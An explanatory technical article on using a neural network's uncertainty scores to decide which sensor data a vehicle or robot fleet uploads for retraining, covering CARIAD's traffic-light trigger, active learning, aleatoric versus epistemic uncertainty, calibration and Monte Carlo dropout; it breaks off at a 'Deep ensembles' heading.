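# Using a neural network's own uncertainty to decide what a deployed fleet uploads

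## Why a fleet must choose what to upload, and the case for asking the network

Many cars, robots and satellites now run neural networks, programs that learn a task such as recognising pedestrians from large numbers of labelled examples. A fleet is a group of machines that run the same network and can send data to a central server. Fleets are a good source of new training examples because they meet situations that the network's developers never recorded. They also record far more than they can send, so each machine needs an onboard rule, which engineers call a trigger, for selecting the data to keep for upload.

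With a simple trigger, a car might save the seconds around every hard braking, or every image taken in snow. An uncertainty trigger instead uses an uncertainty score that the network produces along with its answer. The score is meant to rise when the answer may be wrong, and the machine keeps the data whenever the score passes a threshold. This is appealing because the score may reveal the network's errors even though the machine doesn't have the correct answers.

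### CARIAD's traffic-light trigger

CARIAD, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, described a trigger of this kind in *The importance of data selection and uncertainty estimation* (2022). The trigger is part of INSTINCT, a program that runs in the car and filters sensor data in real time. In CARIAD's example, a detection network marks the traffic lights in images from the car's cameras. INSTINCT calculates an uncertainty score for each light, then combines these into one score for the image. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the car records the image and sends it to the cloud. Otherwise the car ignores the image, on the reasoning that it would add nothing to training.

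Nico Schmidt, the machine learning engineer who wrote the article, has also presented the trigger in a talk. According to the summary in *Intelligent Data Selection for Continual Learning of AI Functions*, the scores come from the detector's softmax outputs, the numbers between 0 and 1, summing to 1, that a network assigns to the possible answers. The images the trigger picks out include distant lights and objects that the detector wrongly marked as traffic lights (false positives).

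CARIAD expects the method to do more than improve traffic-light detection. CARIAD's *How the Big Loop powers data-driven development for ADAS/AD* (2022) claims that INSTINCT could use uncertainty alone to pick out a pink elephant on the road, an object nobody had specified in advance.

Neither article supports its claims with measurements. CARIAD does not say what share of images the trigger uploads, how many of those contain a detection error, how many errors stay below the threshold, or how much the detector improved after retraining. It does not appear to have published such figures since. The only number available is a 99.9% cut in data collection, which the events company WeAreDevelopers raises as a hypothetical in its advertisement for *Finding the unknown unknowns*, a talk by CARIAD's Liang Yu. Even a measured cut of that size would be little evidence that the trigger works, because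 a car that uploaded one image in 1,000 at random would achieve the same cut.

It is also unclear how much of this Volkswagen uses today. In 2022 CARIAD planned to build the Big Loop, the wider system around INSTINCT, into E3 2.0, an architecture for the group's brands due in the middle of the decade. Retrofitted cars would run it in the meantime, and Butcher (2022), in *VW’s Cariad looks to harness intelligent data collection for development*, reported that it was already being used to develop and test driving functions. But the software CARIAD delivered in 2025 included releases for two earlier versions, E3 1.1 and E3 1.2. Volkswagen once wanted CARIAD to build a single software stack for the whole group but now relies on Rivian, Bosch, XPeng and others, according to Industriemagazin's *Kapitulation oder Geniestreich?*. On an undated careers page, CARIAD still describes using the entire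 connected fleet as a future step.

Volkswagen Group collects data from customers' cars, but it names different triggers: the emergency braking assistant, full braking by the driver and sudden evasive manoeuvres. Škoda (2026), one of the group's brands, announced in January 2026 that the programme would expand from Germany to around 40 European countries. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* likewise describes selected, event-triggered recordings from customers' cars, starting in April 2026. When CARIAD (2026) and Bosch concluded their joint development of driver assistance software in July, they reported recording rare situations with fleets of up to 1,500 vehicles but did not mention INSTINCT or uncertainty.

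This is not evidence that the uncertainty trigger failed. INSTINCT may still be running in development cars, and Volkswagen may have reasons unrelated to accuracy for preferring braking events. It tells customers that their cars send data only in special situations, and it can name those situations in one sentence. A threshold on a network's score is harder to explain, although Volkswagen does not give this as its reason.

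### The loop, and why common scenes crowd out rare ones

Any fleet that learns from its own data needs some version of the Big Loop. First, every car receives the same network. As the cars drive, a trigger selects snapshots of sensor data, which the cars upload to a central store. The snapshots need labels, which are the answers the network should have given, such as a box around each traffic light and the light's colour. People or a program can supply these labels (CARIAD mentions "pseudo-labelling", the usual name for labelling by a program). Developers then retrain the network with the new examples and test it.

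In CARIAD's design, the new version first runs on an isolated computer in the car, where engineers can monitor it under real conditions. This resembles shadow mode, in which a network runs without controlling the car and engineers compare its output with what the driver did or what happened next. If the new version does well, the cars receive it over the air and the loop starts again.

CARIAD updates INSTINCT in the same round. This matters for an uncertainty trigger because the score depends on the network that produces it. If retraining has taught the network to handle traffic lights in fog, foggy images should stop raising the score, and the trigger should select whatever the new version still handles badly. A rule such as "keep every image taken in fog" would keep collecting foggy images until somebody changed it.

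A fleet must choose what to upload because its cars produce so much data. Wang, He and Shi (2025), in *AVS*, cite an earlier study's figure of 14 terabytes a day for an autonomous vehicle that logs all its sensors continuously. To send that much within the day, each car would need a steady connection of about 1.3 gigabits per second. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to upload raw logs routinely, given the limits of mobile networks and the cost of cloud services. A car with fewer sensors produces less data, but the problem remains for a large fleet. Ponso, Bonfitto and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Data Volumes Generated by Automated Vehicles*, estimated the volumes for Europe and found that current infrastructure could not carry the raw sensor output.

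Ponso and colleagues also found that cars could upload processed data in real time, since a list of detected objects is several orders of magnitude smaller than the images. Such a list may be enough for monitoring a fleet, but it is usually not enough for retraining. It includes the network's errors and omits anything the network overlooked, such as a cyclist, so whoever corrects it needs the images.

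The upload budget is the share of recorded data that the operator can send, store and label in a given period. A better mobile connection would ease only the limit on sending.

If a fleet chose its uploads at random, it would mostly send pictures of ordinary driving. CARIAD notes that cars spend most of their time in similar situations, which the data already covers and the models handle well. Many of the images are also repetitive, because a camera often takes 30 or more a second, and those taken while the car waits at a red light are nearly identical. Software can remove the repeats. Wang and colleagues reduce each image to a 64-bit signature and discard a new image if its signature is too close to an earlier one. But this still leaves a very large number of distinct images of uneventful roads.

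Suppose, hypothetically, that one image in a million shows a traffic light hanging sideways after a storm. A thousand cars, each driving for an hour a day with one camera at 30 images a second, record 108 million images a day, and about 108 of them show such a light. If the operator can upload only 10,000 images a day and picks them at random, the chance of uploading even one image of a sideways light is about 1% a day.

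### Choosing from a pool and choosing from a stream

The same problem arose in machine learning long before cars had neural networks. Researchers call the general approach active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the training examples that people label. Two papers from 1994 describe the forms most relevant to fleets.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, wanted to sort news stories by topic. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a topic and there is money to label 500, they point out, a random sample will usually contain no member of the topic at all. (The chance of this is about 61%.) Their alternative, which they named uncertainty sampling, works in rounds:

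- train a first classifier on a few labelled texts
- apply it to every unlabelled text
- pick out the small number of texts about which it is least certain
- have a person label these
- train a new classifier on everything labelled so far, and repeat.

A two-class classifier estimates the probability *P*(*C*|**w**) that a text with the words **w** belongs to the class *C*. It is least certain when this estimate is closest to 0.5.

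Lewis and Gale tested the method on 319,463 titles from the Associated Press newswire, with ten topics that each covered less than half a percent of the titles. They started from three examples of a topic and added four titles a round until they had 999. They measured the classifier's F-score, which combines the share of a topic's stories that it finds with the share of its picks that are correct. A perfect score is 1. For stories about Burma, training on the 999 chosen titles gave an average F-score of 0.653, compared with 0.464 for training on all 319,463. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same F-score.

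The 500-fold saving is a best case. For six of the ten topics, the small chosen sample beat the full set, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that their training method used large amounts of data poorly. On one topic, no selection method worked. The result shows that selecting by uncertainty can save much labelling when the class of interest is rare, but not how large the saving would be for a modern vision network.

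Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, approached the matter from theory. Their learner has to find the rule that divides inputs into two classes. After it has seen a set *S* of labelled examples, many candidate rules may still fit. The region of uncertainty is the set of inputs on which these candidates disagree:

*R*(*S*) = { *x* : two candidate rules both fit *S* but classify *x* differently }

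Labelling an input outside this region gives the learner no new information, because every remaining candidate already gives the same answer for it. The probability α that a new random input falls inside the region shrinks towards zero as learning goes on, and so does the value of labelling inputs at random. Cohn and colleagues therefore proposed selective sampling, which means examining random inputs without their labels and requesting labels only for those inside *R*(*S*).

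The gain can be very large in simple cases. Suppose a learner must locate a boundary on a line from 0 to 1 to within a distance ε. With random examples, the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to (1/ε) ln(1/ε). If it can choose each point, it can keep halving the interval that must contain the boundary, and the number grows only in proportion to ln(1/ε). Ten halvings narrow the interval to less than a thousandth of the line. However, the theory assumes that the labels contain no noise and that some candidate rule is exactly right, and neither assumption is safe for street scenes.

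Selective sampling also requires that drawing an unlabelled input take almost no effort compared with labelling it. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (Atlas, Cohn and Ladner, 1989) had already stated this condition. A fleet comes close to meeting it, since the cars are on the road anyway.

The practical difference between the two papers is whether the algorithm can score all the data before any is selected. Lewis and Gale's classifier could score an entire stored collection, called a pool, before anyone picked the highest-scoring items. Cohn and colleagues describe a filter that can accept or reject inputs one at a time as they arrive, which researchers call stream-based selection.

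CARIAD has both kinds of source. Its data lake of earlier recordings is a pool, with enough computing power to analyse the whole collection at once. Its test cars and its customers' cars offer only a stream, and the computers in customers' cars are weak. CARIAD still regards customers' cars as the most valuable of the three sources, because there are millions of them and they go everywhere.

Choosing images from a stream is harder than choosing them from a pool. A server with a pool can take the 10,000 most uncertain images and meet its budget exactly. A car must set a threshold in advance, and the number of images above it depends on the day's driving. A week of heavy rain may use up the budget if the threshold is too low, while the car sends almost nothing if it is too high. Lewis and Gale mention such a threshold as a possible shortcut, but only to save computing time, and the discussion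 after Liang Yu's talk touched on thresholds that change over time.

Cars may also duplicate each other's uploads. When a thousand cars pass the same damaged traffic light, each may upload an image of it, because no car has access to what the others have sent. The server can remove the duplicates later, but it cannot recover an image that fell below the threshold, because the car has not kept it. According to Wang and colleagues, storage in production vehicles tends to be small and built for narrow purposes, such as recording the seconds around a crash.

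### The argument in four premises

The case for using an uncertainty trigger under these conditions rests on four premises.

1. The network can compute an uncertainty score on board.
2. Inputs with a high score contain errors far more often than other inputs do.
3. Labelling the high-scoring inputs, within the upload budget, improves the next network more than labelling the same number of other inputs.
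4. The serious errors are among those that raise the score.

The car must compute the score on board, because otherwise it would have to upload an image to find out whether the image was worth uploading. The computation must also keep up with the sensors. At 30 images a second, it has about 33 milliseconds per image, on a computer that is also driving the car or assisting the driver.

Premise 2 lets the car use the score in place of the right answer. If labels were available on board, the car could compare them with the network's output and upload the mistakes. Without labels, as Lewis and Gale put it, the classifier itself must be used to guess which examples it gets wrong. If *u* is the score and τ is the threshold, the premise is that *P*(error | *u* > τ) is much larger than *P*(error | *u* ≤ τ). If the two were equal, the trigger would find errors no more often than random selection and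 would need more computation.

The argument also needs a separate premise about training, because finding errors does not correct them. A high score may come from an image too dark or blurred for a person to label, and a thousand high-scoring images may all show the same junction. In both cases the trigger satisfies the second premise, but the uploads use up the budget and improve the network very little. The premise must also compare high-scoring inputs with the same number of other inputs, because almost any new data may help a network somewhat. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019), a study of driving agents that learn by imitation, states the premise as a hypothesis in nearly this form and tests it with training sets of equal size, one of which contains the recordings with the highest total uncertainty.

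Measured improvement also depends on the test set. Schmidt recommends testing a retrained network on collections of rare cases as well as on random data. A network that has learned to recognise sideways traffic lights will hardly score better on a random sample of driving, because the sample contains almost none of them. A network can also improve on average while getting worse in a particular situation.

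Premise 2 concerns the fraction of uploaded images that contain errors, while premise 4 concerns the fraction of serious errors that the cars upload, *P*(*u* > τ | serious error). One can be high while the other is low. Suppose that 10,000 of a million images contain an error, and that the cars upload 10,000 images, of which 3,000 contain an error. That is a rate of 30%, against 1% overall, so the trigger works very well by the standard of premise 2. But the other 7,000 images with errors are never uploaded. If those include the missed pedestrians, and the errors in the uploaded 3,000 mostly involve distant traffic lights of no consequence, the loop will keep improving the network on distant traffic lights rather than on pedestrians.

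An error with a low uncertainty score is a confident error, and CARIAD's pink elephant example depends on the network not making one on the road. The method has had this risk from the start. Cohn and colleagues considered a simple trigger for a network whose output runs from 0 to 1, which treats any output between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. They warned that networks tend to become "overly confident" in regions they have not learned. In their example, the inputs of one class lie in two separate areas, and the first random sample included no examples of that class from the area on the right. The trained network's uncertain outputs lay almost entirely on the left, so the algorithm requested its new labels there. After ten rounds of selection and retraining, it had still ignored the area on the right.

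## What it means for a network to be uncertain

A classification network assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the simplest uncertainty scores use only these probabilities. If *p*₁ is the highest probability and *p*₂ the second highest, the usual choices are:

- one minus the top confidence, 1 − *p*₁
- the margin between the top two classes, *p*₁ − *p*₂ (a small margin means high uncertainty)
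- the entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where the sum runs over all classes *k*.

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when all answers are equally likely. It is measured here in bits, so the maximum for two classes is 1 bit.

With only two classes, all of these scores rank images in the same order, and so does Lewis and Gale's rule of choosing the texts with probabilities closest to 0.5. With more classes, the order can differ. Suppose a network gives one traffic light probabilities of 0.50 for red, 0.49 for amber and 0.01 for green, and gives another light 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Both lights have a top confidence of 0.50. The first is more uncertain by margin (0.01 against 0.25), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.50 bits against 1.07).

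### Noise and ignorance

Probabilities can be spread out for different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% with little data to go on.

The 50% chance is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input and which more training data would not remove. The doubt about the 20% is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the forecaster or the network has not learned and which suitable training data would reduce. A distant, blurred traffic light causes mostly aleatoric uncertainty, because the image may not contain enough detail to tell red from amber. A traffic light design missing from the training data can cause epistemic uncertainty even in a sharp image.

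Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who just has to make a decision. A car whose network is uncertain about a traffic light should slow down whatever the source. But the source matters when choosing what to upload, because a label can help only with what the network can learn.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) estimated both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and far from the camera. In one image, the network failed to mark the footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty was high there. Training on all 367 street images instead of a quarter of them lowered the epistemic measure by about 30% and left the aleatoric measure almost unchanged.

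Kendall and Gal also found that both measures were about equally good at identifying misclassified pixels. Either measure can therefore support premise 2, that the network makes more errors on high-scoring inputs. The difference between them matters for premise 3, that labelling those inputs improves the next network.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

A single prediction of 50/50 looks the same whether the image is ambiguous or the network has never met anything like it. An ensemble, which is several networks trained for the same task, provides more information because its members can give different probabilities for the same image. For an ensemble of *M* members, where *p*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of member *m* and *p̄* is the average prediction, the standard split is:

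*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*⁽ᵐ⁾) + *I*

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members, which researchers usually read as the aleatoric part. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information, and they read it as the epistemic part. It equals the average divergence of the members from their joint prediction:

*I* = (1/*M*) Σ *D*(*p*⁽ᵐ⁾ ‖ *p̄*), where *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ)

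If all members give the same probabilities, *I* is zero.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) also uses mutual information, in a selection method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). The goal is to label the input whose label would reveal most about the model's parameters. This is very hard to calculate directly for a model with many parameters. However, the label reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters reveal about the label, so BALD calculates the same quantity from the predicted probabilities. It selects inputs for which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual predictions are confident.

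To illustrate the split, suppose two networks classify a traffic light as red or green, and the light is red.

| Member A (red/green) | Member B (red/green) | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1/99 | 1/99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the middle row the average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, and subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.92 bits.

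The image in the middle row is the most worth uploading, because at least one member must be badly wrong about it and we can find out which by labeling it. A trigger that uses total entropy would upload the image in the top row just as readily, although the light may be so blurred that a person could not label it either. A trigger that uses mutual information would not upload the top image.

Neither trigger would upload the image in the bottom row, a confident error in which both members mistake a red light for a green one. Every number in the row would be the same if the light really were green, so no threshold on these scores can separate the error from a correct answer. Lowering the threshold below 0.08 bits would catch the error, but it would also upload all the ordinary images with the same score.

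### What an uncertainty score does not measure

Poor calibration, new kinds of objects, hard-to-interpret images, and danger are separate issues, and a road scene can involve one without the others. People often treat a high uncertainty score as a sign of any of them.

Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*, *P*(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*. To check this, engineers group predictions of similar confidence and compare that confidence with the fraction of the group that is correct. If a network assigns a 60% probability of red to many distant, blurred lights, and 60% of them are red, it is both uncertain about these lights and well calibrated.

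Good calibration does not guarantee a useful trigger. A network that gave every answer 90% confidence, and was right 90% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers. A threshold can still work for an overconfident network if the network gives its errors lower confidence than its correct answers. Even a perfectly calibrated network can make confident errors. If it classifies 100 million images with 99.9% confidence, about 100,000 of the answers are wrong.

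Novelty is how far an input lies from the training data. Suppose a car meets a three-wheeled delivery vehicle in bright daylight, and its network has learned only the classes car, truck and bicycle. The network must divide all the probability among these classes, and it may give 99% to "car". The uncertainty score is then low, even though the vehicle is new and wrongly classified. The blurred traffic light gets a high score, even though the training data may contain thousands like it.

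Novelty often raises the uncertainty score. When Kendall and Gal applied their street-scene network to photographs of rooms, its measure of epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold. But a room differs from a street nearly everywhere in the image. An unfamiliar vehicle may resemble a familiar one in most respects, so it may raise the score less.

An image can also be difficult for people, for the network, or for both. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared uncertainty scores with how much people disagreed when labelling the same photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. For almost all methods the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so the scores only partly reflect how difficult an image is for people. For a fleet, the most useful images to label are probably those that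 are hard for the network but easy for people, such as the delivery vehicle, rather than the blurred light, whose colour people may only be able to guess.

The usual scores also don't measure the consequences of an error. If a network can't distinguish whether a parked vehicle is a van or a truck, its prediction may have an entropy of 1 bit. If it assigns a 5% probability to a shape in the road being a pedestrian, the entropy is only 0.29 bits.

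Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show how a score can include severity. Someone first decides what each mistake would cost. The uncertainty is then the lowest expected cost of any available action:

*u* = min over actions *a* of Σ *p*(*z*) · cost(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the true state of the road

If every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, this formula gives one minus the top confidence. Now suppose the penalty is 1 for needless braking, 100 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.1 for confusing a van with a truck. At a 5% probability of a pedestrian, the expected penalty is 5 for driving on and 0.95 for braking, so the score is the smaller value, 0.95. The parked vehicle scores only 0.05, so the possible pedestrian now ranks above it, whereas ranking by entropy gives the opposite order.

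The trigger still depends on the network's own probabilities. If the network gives the pedestrian a probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from driving on is 0.001, and the car doesn't upload the image.

### The case for collecting only on epistemic uncertainty

A trigger based on total entropy could use up the upload budget on images of raindrops on the lens and lights half a kilometre away. Triggering only on epistemic uncertainty is meant to avoid this waste.

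Houlsby and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data that included a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Selecting by total entropy performed poorly because it does not distinguish noise from ignorance, while BALD did well. The two methods performed alike when the data contained no noise, and also on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that these contained little noise. Their classifiers were Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model for which good approximations of the two terms exist. Such approximations are harder to obtain for a large neural network.

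Eren and Oztop (2024), in *Sample Efficient Robot Learning in Supervised Effect Prediction Tasks*, applied the same principle to a simulated robot arm that learns where a ball will go when the arm hits it. They replaced the entropy split with the product of the total uncertainty, the distance to the nearest training example, and the rate at which errors in that region had recently been falling. Where the robot already had many examples and had stopped improving, the method treated the remaining uncertainty as noise. The robot learned more accurately than with standard methods while using few trials. A fleet operator could similarly track whether labelled images of fog, for example, are still improving the network.

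### Whether the two parts can be separated in practice

The argument for epistemic triggers depends on the calculated parts corresponding to real noise and real ignorance. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that allow the split. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic scores had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, so a trigger would upload much the same images whichever score it used. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also scarcer in the training data, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

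Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found that the aleatoric score can include some of a network's ignorance. They trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of a set of small photographs. The noise in the photographs stayed the same, so the aleatoric score should not have started high and fallen as the networks saw more data, but it did. A trigger that ignores the aleatoric part could therefore discard images from which the network would have learned.

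Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that part of the difficulty comes from the formula itself. If one member gives probabilities of 100/0 and another gives 90/10, the total entropy is 0.29 bits, and the formula assigns 0.23 to the aleatoric part and only 0.05 to the epistemic part. No other pair of two-class predictions with this total has a larger epistemic part. When the average prediction of two members is this confident (95/5), the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part, whatever the real source of the uncertainty.

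Larger networks tend to be more confident. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share but required more computation. An operator who installs a larger network may therefore have to lower the threshold on mutual information, even if the new network has the same gaps in its training.

BALD did not avoid noise in one case. In *Specific Emitter Identification via Active Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained networks to recognise individual radio transmitters by small irregularities in their signals. Choosing signals with BALD gave the best accuracy on WiFi transmitters, but on aircraft transponders it gave worse accuracy than a conventional network. Wang and Wang attribute this to noisy signals and overlapping classes, the conditions in which an epistemic score should have the greatest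 advantage.

More recent work suggests that networks separate the two parts better if they learn them from different information. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with a separate branch for each part. One branch learns to predict the network's errors, and the other learns to predict ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the epistemic score was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for both.

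These results weaken the claim that the two parts cannot be separated, but they do not show that the entropy formula can separate them, because the networks learn from additional labels. To measure an image's ambiguity through disagreement, a fleet operator would have to pay several people to label it.

### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other even in a very simple case. Suppose only two models still fit the data, and one is certain of "yes" while the other is certain of "no". This is an extreme form of the middle row of the table above. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible. A third school defines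 it by distance from the training data, which cannot be determined from the information in this example.

Wimmer and colleagues prefer a definition based on ignorance. They point out that if a learner knows nothing, and so considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than lack of knowledge. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) says that one proposed replacement, the variance of the predicted probabilities, avoids several of these objections. Using variance would make no difference in the traffic-light example, where the variance between members is zero in the top and bottom rows and high in the middle.

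The word "irreducible" is misleading too. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The colour of a distant light may be impossible to determine from one image but clear two seconds later, when the car is closer. A network that processes video could use the later images. If the trigger discards every blurred light as noise, the operator loses recordings that such a network could learn from.

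*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, and its usual definition, as the reducible kind of uncertainty, cannot both be right. In Young's example, all the training data comes from one region and carries no information about a second region, where a single hidden fact determines the answer. The mutual information for the second region stays at 1 bit however much data the learner collects from the first, but one label from the second region reduces it to zero.

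This result is partly encouraging for a fleet, because a trigger that uploads the uncertain image itself obtains a label from the region where one is needed, while random uploads might hardly ever include that region. But Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can depend on how engineers trained it. In one of his settings, the disagreement is noise from the networks' random starting values, multiplied by a setting the engineers chose. In another, it shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. A threshold that worked for one version of the network may therefore be wrong for the next.

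Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the two terms. They argue that "aleatoric uncertainty" is used for several different quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the average entropy of the members. They also show that mutual information can be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. Yet in their active learning experiments, mutual information selected better training examples than total entropy, even where total entropy estimated that uncertainty better. Their explanation is that mutual information approximates how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters, which is more relevant when choosing what to label now. On this evidence, an operator can reasonably rank images by mutual information even if it does not measure everything the network has yet to learn.

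Even a good ranking by disagreement would miss errors that the members share. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on 13 tabular datasets, using generated answers so that the correct uncertainty of a prediction could be calculated. Most methods followed the spread of plausible predictions more closely than the expected error, because they left out the predictor's bias, which is its systematic deviation from the best available prediction. For example, if a network is too simple for its task, all the versions of it that fit the data may agree on the same wrong answer.

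## How uncertainty is computed on board

Premise 1 requires the machine to compute the uncertainty score on board. The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of forward passes, which are runs of the network from image to answer. Suppose a car's camera delivers 10 images a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per image, and each pass takes 30 milliseconds. A score that comes out of the pass the car already makes adds almost no computation. A score that needs ten passes takes 300 milliseconds, so the car cannot compute it for every image.

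### Softmax scores and temperature scaling

Top confidence, margin and entropy all come out of the ordinary pass. The network's last layer produces one number per class, the logit *z*ₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where the sum runs over all classes *j*

The highest of these probabilities is often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The paper attributes the gap to the training loss, which penalises a low probability for the right answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and large networks have the most capacity to do so.

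Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training, which takes a fraction of a second. In the example above, this reduced the average gap from 16.5 to 1.3 points. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

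A trigger gains less from temperature scaling than one might expect from these numbers. With two classes, scaling doesn't change how images rank by confidence, so an operator who uploads the least confident 1% gets the same images as before. With more classes, the ranking can change. The two traffic lights in the previous section, with probabilities of 0.50/0.49/0.01 and 0.50/0.25/0.25, tie on top confidence. At *T* = 2 their top confidences become 0.47 and 0.41, so the second light ranks as more uncertain. The more practical benefit is that a threshold of, say, 70% confidence means roughly the same thing for each new version of the network, provided engineers refit *T* each time.

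Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process later. A temperature fitted on images of summer driving may therefore be wrong in snow.

Temperature scaling also does little to correct overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that softmax can give such inputs unjustifiably high confidence. For two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, which can keep growing as an input moves away from the boundary between the classes. Suppose the training images produce differences of up to 2, or 88% confidence. An unfamiliar object that produces a difference of 10 gets 99.995% confidence, and a temperature of 2 lowers this only to 99.3%.

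### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's alternative makes use of dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally engineers disable dropout after training. In Monte Carlo (MC) dropout they leave it on, and the car scores an image as follows:

- run the image through the network several times, with different units switched off each time
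- average the predicted probabilities to get the answer
- use the differences between the passes as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, for example by calculating their mutual information.

Monte Carlo dropout treats repeated passes through one network, each with different units randomly dropped, as members of an ensemble. It needs no additional networks in memory and works with an existing network trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani show mathematically that the procedure approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is comparatively easy to calculate.

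The drawback is that the method typically needs 10 to 30 passes. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so the result need not take longer than a single pass. That helps on a server with idle processors, but if one pass already uses an onboard computer's full capacity, the computer still has to do at least ten times the arithmetic.

Two groups have compared the speed of MC dropout and single-pass methods on small computers of the kind that drones and satellites carry. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Your Robots!*, ran an object detector on a drone's Nvidia Jetson TX2. Their single-pass method was more than 12 times faster than MC dropout with 20 passes. Nguyen, Sejdinovic and Chin (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Edge Learning for Deep Image Regression in Remote Sensing*, estimated cloud cover in about 80,000 small image patches on a Jetson Orin NX, which they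 consider suitable for satellites. Scoring the patches took 496 to 514 seconds with ten dropout passes (about 6 milliseconds per patch) and 68 to 85 seconds with two single-pass methods (about 1 millisecond per patch). Retraining the network on the few selected patches took only 7 to 13 seconds, far less time than scoring with any of these methods.

Engineers can reduce the computing time by using dropout only in the last layers, because the car then runs the earlier layers just once. If the last layers take 2 of the 30 milliseconds, ten samples take 28 + 10 × 2 = 48 milliseconds. However, the samples then do not measure uncertainty in the earlier layers.

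MC dropout also tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), and its scores depend on the network's architecture and the dropout rate. A higher rate generally makes the passes differ more, even though the network has learned just as much. At a rate of zero, the passes are identical, however unfamiliar the image. A threshold is therefore valid only for the dropout rate engineers used when they set it.

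### Deep ensembles

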